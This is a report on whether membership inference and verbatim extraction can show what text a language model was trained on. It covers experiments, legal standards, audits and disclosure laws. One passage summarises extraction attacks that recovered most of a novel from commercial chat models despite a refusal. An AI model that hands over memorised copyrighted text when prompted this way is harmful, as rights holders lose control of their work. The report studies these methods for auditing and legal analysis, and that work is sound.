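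Extraction can also mislead when a book quotes widely available text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates. Four short passages were extractable, including quotations from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The model had almost certainly trained on those words in other sources. Such a match is evidence that the passage was in the training data, but almost no evidence that the book was.

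Some researchers go further and argue that extraction is unreliable in general, because models can complete passages that had been removed from their training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* replies that these researchers removed exact copies but left near-copies in the data. If so, the models were reproducing training text, and a long match is still evidence that a model was trained on the passage, though it can't identify which copy the developer used.

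### What extraction has found

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used. They took 50 tokens from a book, calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50, and repeated this throughout the book. As a control, they tested Llama models on four books published after the models were trained. Apart from boilerplate and popular quotations, nothing came near the 0.1% probability they required. In one of these books, the most probable continuation fell short of that threshold by 13 orders of magnitude.

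The next table gives the share of each of two novels covered by passages that a model would reproduce with a probability of at least 1%. All three models trained on Books3, which contains both novels.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages sampled from Books3, yet it could generate a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter novel. Most of the 200 books were closer to *Sandman Slim*, whose author, Richard Kadrey, sued Meta. Meta did train on his novel, but extraction would have given him almost no evidence of it.

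How much text a tester can extract also depends on the method. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens. Much of what a model stores is also too improbable ever to appear in its output. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* found that 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* was more probable under Llama 3.1 70B than anything of comparable length in a later novel by the same author, once quotations had been removed, but only 12.3% would probably appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. One control book can't establish an error rate, but the gap is large enough to show that a failed extraction reveals little about whether the model memorized the text.

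Smaller models reproduce less of their training text. Llama 3.1 8B had memorised far less of Coates's book than the 70-billion-parameter version, which fits the capacity results. Extraction is therefore least useful on small models, except for text that appears very many times in the training data.

Post-training has not prevented extraction from commercial chat models. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The researchers recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Even the 4.0% is about 3,200 words, including one passage of 821 words, and is overwhelming evidence that GPT-4.1 trained on that text.

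These figures are not typical rates, because Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised, and they report the best run for each model. Even so, most runs on in-copyright books recovered 10% or less. The results show what is possible for famous books, but they can't be used to rank the four companies because the settings differed between models.

None of the four models could continue a novel published on 31 July 2025, after their training. They also failed on *The Duchess War*, an older and less famous novel that is in Books3. From these failures alone, a claimant could not tell which book was certainly unseen and which may well have been in the training data. GPT-4.1 refused to continue Harry Potter after the first chapter, but a refusal reflects the model's rules and doesn't show what its weights contain.

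For *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote scenes with the right characters and events but reproduced no qualifying passage from the book. A model could learn the characters and events from summaries and fan sites, so a convincing imitation of the plot should be treated as weak evidence that the model was trained on the book.

### Pooling over a whole collection

A newspaper with 10,000 articles may not need a verdict on each one. If a test is only slightly better than guessing on single documents, averaging its scores over many of them can still reveal a difference. Where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the scores are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC for the average of $n$ documents is

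$$\text{AUROC}_n=\Phi\big(\sqrt{n}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}_1)\big)$$

An AUROC of 0.51 for one document becomes 0.79 for 1,000 documents and 0.96 for 5,000. If the signal is half as strong, the claimant needs four times as many documents.

Averaging over many documents magnifies a difference in date or style as much as it magnifies a trace of training, so the comparison group matters far more than in a test of one document.

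*LLM Dataset Inference*, by Maini, Jia and colleagues, turned the idea into a formal test. The claimant supplies a suspect set, such as published chapters, and a private set of the same kind that the developer cannot have had. The tester splits each set in half, computes 52 membership scores for every passage in the first halves, and fits a linear model that weights the scores by how well they separate the two sets. The tester then applies these weights to the second halves and uses a t-test to check whether the suspect passages look more member-like on average. The second step needs fresh passages because some of the 52 scores would separate almost any two groups by chance.

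They tried it on a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model with 20 parts of the Pile, using up to 1,000 passages from each set. The p-value was below 0.001 for 19 parts and 0.01 for the other. When both sets came from held-out text, the lowest p-value was 0.58, so there were no false positives at their threshold of 0.1. About 100 passages were enough for more than half of the parts. The test worked better on larger models and when the developer had left duplicates in the training data.

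Finding no false positives in 20 tests is limited evidence, because the true rate could still be as high as 14%. These tests also used half as many passages, which would make a small bias harder to notice. The researchers had tried six ways of cleaning the scores and chose one of the three that did not give p-values below 0.1 on held-out books or patents.

Zhang and colleagues object mainly to the private set, because the unpublished drafts that Maini and colleagues suggest match published text poorly. Training on *similar* documents is just as serious a problem. In the OLMo 2 experiment, it lowered the loss on an arXiv paper almost twice as much as inserting the paper itself did. A pooled test comparing arXiv papers with an imperfectly matched private set would detect the resulting difference in loss with great statistical confidence.

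A publisher can make its published and unpublished articles comparable by choosing at random which ones to publish. An examining body could do the same with its questions. Other people's reactions to the published material could still end up in the training data, but this is a minor concern for obscure material.

In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) measured how the AUROC grows with the amount of text. They adapted dataset inference to Pythia 6.9B and compared training text with held-out text from three parts of the Pile.

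| Amount of text | arXiv | Hacker News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
| One paragraph | 0.528 | 0.511 | 0.523 |
| One document | 0.697 | 0.513 | 0.560 |
| 500 documents | 0.943 ± 0.025 | 0.709 ± 0.340 | 0.844 ± 0.132 |

For arXiv papers the gain is large, but the Hacker News result is too unstable to distinguish failure from near-perfect detection. The growth is also less orderly than the formula predicts. Collections of a few dozen arXiv papers scored barely above chance, and lower than single papers. This may be because the researchers used different statistics for documents and collections. They also built 1,000 overlapping collections from a few thousand held-out papers, so the collections were not independent.

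The method of Puerto and colleagues also needs 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members to learn its weights, which few claimants can supply. A publisher in a dispute has no known members, because the dispute is about whether the model was trained on any of its texts.

Both studies used models trained on the Pile, which is much smaller than a modern corpus. If a larger corpus reduced each document's trace to a tenth, a claimant would need a hundred times as many documents for the same result. Pooling is more promising for fine-tuning data. When Puerto and colleagues continued a model's training on new documents, the AUROC for collections exceeded 0.88. Pooling can't help with data that leaves no trace, and the tests on RL prompts in the WildTrace experiments were at chance level. Pooling also needs token probabilities, as does ranking planted strings.

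| Method | Small models | Very large models and training runs | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted strings | Need about 1,000 copies of a long string | Probably need fewer copies in a larger model; untested at the frontier | Error rate still known; power untested; needs token probabilities |
| Watermarked text | Plausible for small fine-tuning sets | Needs more marked text than one publisher owns | Can use written answers; best suited to fine-tuning data |
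| Long verbatim passages | Seldom found | Very strong for some famous books, absent for most | Possible in some chat models; refusals can hide stored text |
| Pooling over a collection | Weaker signal, so more documents | Works on Pile-trained models; untested on modern corpora | Good for fine-tuning data, not for RL prompts; needs token probabilities |

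## What a court or an auditor can conclude

A publisher that plants strings in its articles and later detects them in a commercial model has strong evidence that the developer trained on those articles. That would prove only one of several facts in a copyright case. Disputes over language models involve at least four separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What could prove it | What a positive membership test adds |
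|---|---|---|
| The text was in the training data | Training records, an admission, long verbatim output | As much support as its likelihood ratio allows |
| The developer obtained the text unlawfully | Download logs, receipts, licences | Nothing |
| The model stores a copy | Extraction of the text | Very little |
| The model gives the text to users | Saved answers from ordinary use | Nothing direct |

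Membership inference addresses only the first claim. It can't show where the developer got its copy, because a purchased ebook and a pirated one with the same words leave the same trace. The source can matter a great deal. Sag writes in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors, treated acquiring books from pirate libraries as a separate use from training. Sag thinks courts should not separate the two, but accepts that using pirate libraries could count against a developer.

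A detectable trace of a document also contains much less information than a copy. In the OLMo 2 experiment, inserting an arXiv paper into the training data a single time lowered the paper's loss by 0.023 nats per token, or about 33 bits over 1,000 tokens. Reproducing 1,000 tokens of a scientific paper would require storing a few thousand bits.

Courts disagree about whether a model can itself be a copy. In November 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics that had appeared in its output. The same month, the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. Lemley and Cooper discuss both rulings in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) and note that US courts have not yet faced the question. They expect US courts to find a copy only if someone can easily extract the work.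 A membership score can't show that a work is easy to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these cases, though he and Cooper present their prediction as a reading of current law and call the result unsatisfying as policy.

### The US tests for expert evidence

In US federal courts, a judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. In a *Memorandum Opinion* in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a suit over the training of a legal research tool, Bibas (2023) summarised the requirements as a qualified expert, a reliable methodology and a reasonable fit between the testimony and the case.

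Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a judge assessing a method's reliability can consider whether it can be tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control how people apply it, and whether the relevant field generally accepts it. The judge can weigh these factors flexibly, and no single one is decisive.

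Researchers have tested membership inference extensively and published the results, which satisfies the first two questions, though many of those results would help the opposing side. The error rate is the main obstacle, because nobody outside the company can measure it for a commercial model.

A claimant's expert might reply that *Daubert* allows for a "potential" error rate and offer the share of newer texts that the test wrongly flagged as that rate. The judge should ask how well a blind baseline separates the same texts. An error rate from Pythia or OLMo 2 may fail the fit requirement if the case is about a different model.

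Membership inference has no agreed standards for choosing the score, the threshold or the comparison texts, and these choices can reverse a verdict. Researchers widely use it to measure leakage from models they trained themselves, but Zhang, Das and colleagues reject it as proof to a third party about a model that someone else trained.

These objections don't apply equally to all evidence from a model. If a publisher planted a randomly drawn string and kept proof of the draw, an expert can calculate the test's false-positive rate from how the string was drawn. A claimant might also have a good case for admitting an ordinary membership test against a company that fully fine-tuned a public model on a few thousand documents, provided the expert had the original base model and well-matched non-members.

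Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that, to be reliable under *Daubert*, a test must also work when the accused developer has reworded texts before training. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three passes, either on original texts or on paraphrases written by other language models, then ran nine membership tests using the originals. The tests detected a signal when the model had trained on the originals, but performed much worse when it had trained on the paraphrases.

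The experiment is a good reason not to rely on membership inference to catch a developer who wants to hide something, but a weaker reason to exclude a positive result. Paraphrasing makes the test miss texts the developer used without making it flag texts the developer never used. A developer also has to copy a novel before paraphrasing it, so a claim about that copy could survive even if the test found nothing.

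The evidence may not be enough to win a civil case even if a judge admits it, because the claimant usually has to show that a fact is more likely than not. A positive result with the likelihood ratio of 3.8 from the twin comparison on OLMo 2 would raise a 10% chance of membership only to 30%. The claimant therefore needs other evidence that the developer probably used the text, such as proof that it downloaded a collection containing it.

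A weak test could be more useful at the start of a case, when the complaint has to be plausible but the judge doesn't apply Rule 702 to it. Claimants need help at this stage. In late August 2025 a federal judge dismissed a group of authors' claim of direct infringement. In *Hidden Details of AI Training Data Set Creates Dilemma for Copyright Holders' Infringement Claims*, Morgante (2025) used the ruling to ask how rights holders can prove training when developers keep the datasets secret. A positive membership test could support a complaint alongside other facts. On its own, with an unknown false-positive rate, it shouldn't persuade a careful judge that the claim is even plausible.

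### What proved training in actual cases

A search for rulings that relied on membership inference found none. Parties often file expert reports under seal, so someone may have used the method without any public record of it. In the cases with public rulings, the proof of training came from other evidence.

According to Ertan and colleagues, the 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* relied entirely on documents and the company's own admissions, with no technical analysis of the model's behaviour. The plaintiffs did not need an experiment to show that the copying took place. The court held that training on the books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that permits some copying without a licence.

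In *Kadrey v. Meta*, extraction would have given Richard Kadrey little evidence that Meta had trained on his novel *Sandman Slim*. Meta's 2023 paper on the first Llama models was far better evidence, because it named Books3, which contains the novel, as a source of training data.

A court can establish copying by comparing documents, as it did in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Ross trained its tool on questions and answers called Bulk Memos, which Thomson Reuters said copied the headnotes (short summaries of legal points) in its Westlaw service. *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, reports that the judge relied partly on a concession by Ross's expert and partly on reading the texts. The judge compared 2,830 Bulk Memo questions with the headnotes and the original court opinions, and found copying of 2,243 headnotes.

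The opinions worked rather like a reference model. A question and a headnote about the same case could resemble each other because both came from the same opinion. The judge therefore looked for questions that closely followed the headnote's wording but not the opinion's, because a shared source can't easily explain that pattern. This comparison required the training material, which a claimant can usually get only through *discovery*, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents.

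In most of the larger cases, the parties do not dispute that the model was trained on the plaintiffs' works. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending suits over generative AI and note that, in the cases about training, defendants concede that the training data contained a copy and defend the copying as fair use. The consolidated suits against OpenAI and Microsoft follow this pattern. Sag reports that in October 2026 the judge was considering both sides' requests for a ruling on whether training on books and news articles is fair use, which a better membership test would not help decide.

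Discovery has limits too. In the artists' suit against Stability AI, the plaintiffs wanted a University of Chicago researcher to examine the defendants' confidential material and source code. The defendants objected that the researcher was a "functional" competitor because of projects to protect art from AI training. internetcases' *Court bars expert from accessing AI source code* reports that the court refused access. The plaintiffs could look for another expert, but developers may often distrust the people best able to test their models.

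New suits keep arriving. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) counts eight in that month. Membership inference may become more important if developers stop conceding what they trained on or no longer have the records.

### Can a developer refute a positive result?

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes how a developer could dispute a correct claim that an item was in the training data. The developer keeps a training log of the data batches and the resulting changes to the model's weights. To dispute the claim, the developer finds each update that used the item and tries many other batches that don't contain it. The developer then replaces the original batch in the log with the one that would have changed the weights most similarly.

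Anyone who replays the altered log will find that each step leads to the next within a small tolerance. The log therefore appears to be evidence that the developer could have reached practically the same model without the disputed item. Kong and colleagues call this a *proof of repudiation*. They produced valid proofs for at least 98.8% of the training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The method doesn't depend on which membership test the accuser used.

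The argument is a valid objection to anyone who presents a membership score as certain. If an ordinary text leaves only a faint trace, a similar text could have left nearly the same one. But the proof shows only that the developer *could* have trained without the item, while a court needs to know whether it did. In these experiments the developer had used the item and then edited the log. A company that offered such a log as its real training record would be giving false evidence, and the claimant could ask for the original log, the data files and testimony under oath.

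The method also fails for unusual items. Kong and colleagues could not generate valid proofs for them, and proved a version of this result for linear models. This makes sense because no other batch changes the weights in quite the same way. Unusual texts are also among the easiest to detect, so the method works best against accusations that were already weak. Kong and colleagues did not try it on a large language model, where a single saved copy of 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes.

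An honest developer has simpler replies. It can search its training data for the text and let the claimant's expert check the search. It can also run the claimant's test on similar texts that it can prove it never collected. If the test flags 30% of them, the claimed 1% false-positive rate is wrong for that kind of text.

### Privacy audits

Privacy regulators also use membership inference, to assess whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Developers have a reason to claim that it is, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies only to personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explains how authorities should assess that claim.

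Webinar slides from the EDPB secretariat (2025) summarise the standard that a model can be anonymous if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data used to create it or obtain that data through queries. The slides list membership inference among the attacks a model should resist. The others include *attribute inference*, which guesses a missing fact about a person, *regurgitation*, in which the model repeats training text, and *model inversion* and *reconstruction*, which try to recover the training data. The authority can also look at how the developer selected and prepared the data, and at audits and documentation.

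Resisting a membership test is therefore one piece of evidence among several, and the Opinion calls for case-by-case assessment. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's Guidance on AI Models and Data Protection* says the likelihood of extraction must be "insignificant". *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*, a legal commentary, says authorities should by default thoroughly evaluate claims that a model meets this standard. It also warns that the Opinion leaves authorities much room for interpretation, so their decisions may vary.

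A rights holder wants a positive result and may choose a test that flags too much, whereas a developer claiming anonymity in a privacy audit wants a negative result, which is easiest to get with an insensitive test. On many large models, the loss test has an AUROC close to 0.5 whether or not the model has completely memorised a few people's details. An authority that accepted this as evidence of anonymity would reward the developer for choosing a poor test.

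Suppose an auditor tests 100 personal documents and flags none. On OLMo 2, the best test without a reference model caught at most 1.6% of documents inserted once. At that rate, the auditor would have about a 20% chance of finding nothing even if all 100 documents had been in the training data. But comparison with the twin model caught 79% of papers that appeared eight times. If that rate held for the audited documents and two of them had appeared eight times, the chance of missing both would be only about 4%. The auditor could reasonably report that heavy repetition was unlikely in the sample, but not that the documents were absent from the training data.

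Developers have no good excuse for an insensitive test because, unlike outsiders, they know which records were in the training data, can hold back a random sample and can add invented records before training. If an audit detects 90% of invented records inserted four times, its failure to flag real records with four copies is some evidence that the model reveals little about them. Kong and colleagues say their refutation doesn't apply to this kind of internal test.

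The audit should also report results for the most exposed records separately, because a model that outputs one person's address exposes that person even if it can no longer reproduce anyone else's.

### Benchmark audits

An auditor who finds that a model was trained on an exam still doesn't know how much this raised its score. A null result doesn't show that the score is clean, since practice through reinforcement learning may raise it without leaving a trace that a loss test can detect. A developer might also train on reworded questions, and the paraphrasing experiment suggests that a test using the original wording would then lose much of its power.

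A more direct approach is to compare accuracy on public questions with accuracy on new ones. An examining body could write 1,000 questions, publish 500 chosen at random and keep the rest private. If a later model answers 80% of the published questions and 70% of the private ones correctly, the gap is about 3.7 times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. A difference in difficulty is also unlikely to explain it, because the published questions were chosen at random.

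This comparison measures how much a model benefits from exposure to the published questions, including through websites that discuss them. It can't show that the developer deliberately trained on the exam. But someone who relies on the score mainly needs to know whether the model will do as well on new questions, and the comparison shows this even for models that return only text. The body must keep the private questions out of the developer's logs, since testing the model through the developer's own service gives the developer the questions.

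### Running a test that others can check

A tester should start with the base model if the developer has released it, because post-training can weaken the signal. If the developer has released several sizes trained on the same data, a larger one will usually be easier to test. The tester needs confirmation that the data was the same, because a positive result from the larger model is weak evidence about a smaller one trained on a different corpus.

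The tester should then measure sensitivity on known members that resemble the disputed text in kind, length and likely number of copies. For a commercial model, these might be documents the developer has licensed or admitted using. Wikipedia articles would be a poor substitute for an obscure report, because copies of them appear all over the web. In litigation, a court could order the developer to provide random samples of members and non-members. But a developer that can provide them can usually search its records for the disputed text too, which makes the test unnecessary unless those records are incomplete.

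The tester also has to choose the score, the threshold and the comparison group before looking at the disputed texts. If someone tries 15 scores, each with a 1% false-positive rate, and reports whichever one flags the novel, the overall false-positive rate can be as high as 15%. If the tester deposits a written plan with a third party beforehand, the other side can check that this didn't happen.

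Testing many works creates the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 books at a 1% false-positive rate. If the developer used none of them, the test will flag about 10, and the chance of at least one false flag is above 99.99%. The table shows what the publisher can expect in four cases.

| Books in the training data | Members caught | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
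|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| 100 | 3.8% | 3.8 | 9 | 30% |
| 500 | 3.8% | 19 | 5 | 79% |
| 100 | 60% | 60 | 9 | 87% |

If the publisher sued over only the flagged books and didn't mention the rest, a judge might think each book in the suit had passed a test with a 1% error rate. The expert should always report how many works the publisher tested.

The simplest correction divides the acceptable risk among all the tests. To keep the chance of any false flag below 5% across 1,000 books, each book needs a false-positive rate of 0.005%. Demonstrating that rate would take about 60,000 matched non-members with no false flags, and most membership tests would detect almost no members at that threshold. A less strict correction, the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. It ranks the books by p-value, the chance of a score at least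 that extreme if the model had not been trained on the book. With a limit of 10%, flagging only one book requires a p-value below 0.0001, but ten books can be flagged if the tenth-lowest p-value is below 0.001. This is more practical when the publisher plans to check each flagged book against other evidence.

The publisher can also check whether the total number of flags is surprisingly high. If none of the books were in the training data and the test results were independent, the number of flags would average 10, with a standard deviation of about 3. Thirty flags would then be strong evidence that the developer had trained on some of the books, though it would not show which ones. But if the true false-positive rate for this kind of book were 3%, the publisher should expect 30 flags even if the developer had used none of them, and correcting for multiple tests would not fix the wrong error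 rate.

### Disclosure duties in the EU

Laws that make developers disclose their training data could make much of this testing unnecessary. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the template described in the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), providers list large public datasets and describe the private ones. For text collected from the web, they name their crawlers, the collection period and the top 10% of domains. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

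A summary can greatly change the prior probability that a work was in the training data without settling whether it was. If a newspaper's website is on the list, its articles were probably in the data, though the developer may have filtered some out. If a small publisher's site is missing, it may be among the 90% of domains that the list omits. The Commission also recommends that providers tell rights holders more on request, but this is voluntary.

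The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a non-binding resolution of 10 March, asks for much more. Developers would have to provide an itemised list of every protected work they used. If a developer did not fully meet its transparency duties, courts would presume it had used the claimant's work unless it proved otherwise. A developer that lost would also pay the rights holder's reasonable legal costs. The Commission promised in its reply to explore further ways to help rights holders get information and enforce their rights, but did not commit to a presumption.

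The argument for the presumption is that only the developer knows what it collected, and it can avoid the presumption by disclosing. Industry groups object that stricter rules could impose "crippling" burdens on European companies, according to Brussels Signal's *Tech industry sounds alarm over EP's report on AI and copyright* (2026). A complete list would be difficult to produce because web pages often contain text whose owner nobody has identified, and copyright doesn't depend on registration. A duty to answer questions about named works would be easier to meet.

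A French bill from the senator Laure Darcos would create a presumption with a different trigger. A court would presume that a provider had used a protected work once some indication from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in April 2026, but the National Assembly ran out of time to consider it on 19 November, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée à l'Assemblée* (2026).

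*Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion piece in Journal du Net, objects that the bill would demand impossible proof that a text wasn't used, multiply lawsuits and penalise French AI companies. Technology companies have also warned that some models could leave France, although Boero (2026), in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*, notes that they didn't name any. The objection about proof is only partly right, because a developer with good records can search them and show the results. But a developer that has lost its records, or built on someone else's model, may have no practical way to prove that it didn't use a text.

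The low threshold is the more serious difficulty. If a membership score counted as an indication, the publisher with 1,000 books would have about ten presumptions in its favour against a developer that had used none of them. French courts could prevent this by asking for a false-positive rate before accepting a score as an indication. They could also require facts that are easier to check, such as a crawler's visits to the publisher's site.

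### Disclosure proposals in the US

*Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025), from Senator Welch's office, describes the main federal proposal in the United States. Under the act, a copyright owner could ask a federal court to issue a subpoena for training records "sufficient to identify with certainty" whether the developer used the work. The owner would have to swear to a good-faith belief that the developer had used the work. If the developer failed to comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work, and the developer could try to rebut this.

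A membership test could be useful here, because a modest positive result might help justify an owner's sworn belief, and the records would then settle the question. After a false positive, the developer would have to search its records but would not face a presumption of copying. Mondaq's *New House Bill on AI Transparency Aims to Pull Back the Curtain* explains that, under the bill, courts could penalise owners who request subpoenas in bad faith. But the good-faith requirement is subjective, so developers could still face many requests from owners with honest but mistaken beliefs.

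The TRAIN Act reached the House of Representatives in January 2026 after nearly two years without progress in the Senate (Robertson, 2026, *AI transparency bill TRAIN Act introduced in US House*). In February, two senators introduced another transparency bill, the Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting (CLEAR) Act, which the Council for Innovation Promotion (2026) supported. In late November, Giella (2026), in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, still described federal AI policy on copyright as unclear and suggested that the next Congress might be the first to address it comprehensively.

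California already requires developers to publish documentation about their training data. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that developers must say whether the datasets contain copyrighted material. The datasets for almost any large model do, so the owner of a particular novel can't learn from this disclosure whether the novel was used.

A California bill, AB 412, would have let copyright owners ask a developer about specific registered works. Under the text published in GovBuddy's *AB 412* (2026), the developer would have 30 days to search its datasets for exact or substantially similar copies and send the owner a list of any it finds. The search would have to detect excerpts and minor changes, for example by comparing digital fingerprints of the texts. If the developer didn't answer, the owner would have to give it 30 days to correct the failure before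 suing for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per day of delay. Developers that trained only on public datasets or fully licensed works would be exempt.

The bill's supporters argue that owners "must first know how their materials have been used", in the words of its author, quoted by the Assembly committee. The California Senate Judiciary Committee likewise describes it as a transparency measure. *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out* (Mullin, 2025), written for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, welcomed an earlier delay and said the bill threatened small developers. Later amendments limited how often an owner could ask and allowed time to correct a failure, but a small company would still need to build and run the search. A Senate committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, which normally means it goes no further that session.

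A search like the one in AB 412 would still make mistakes, such as missing a heavily edited copy or flagging a review that quotes several pages of a novel. But the developer could test it on planted copies and measure both error rates directly.
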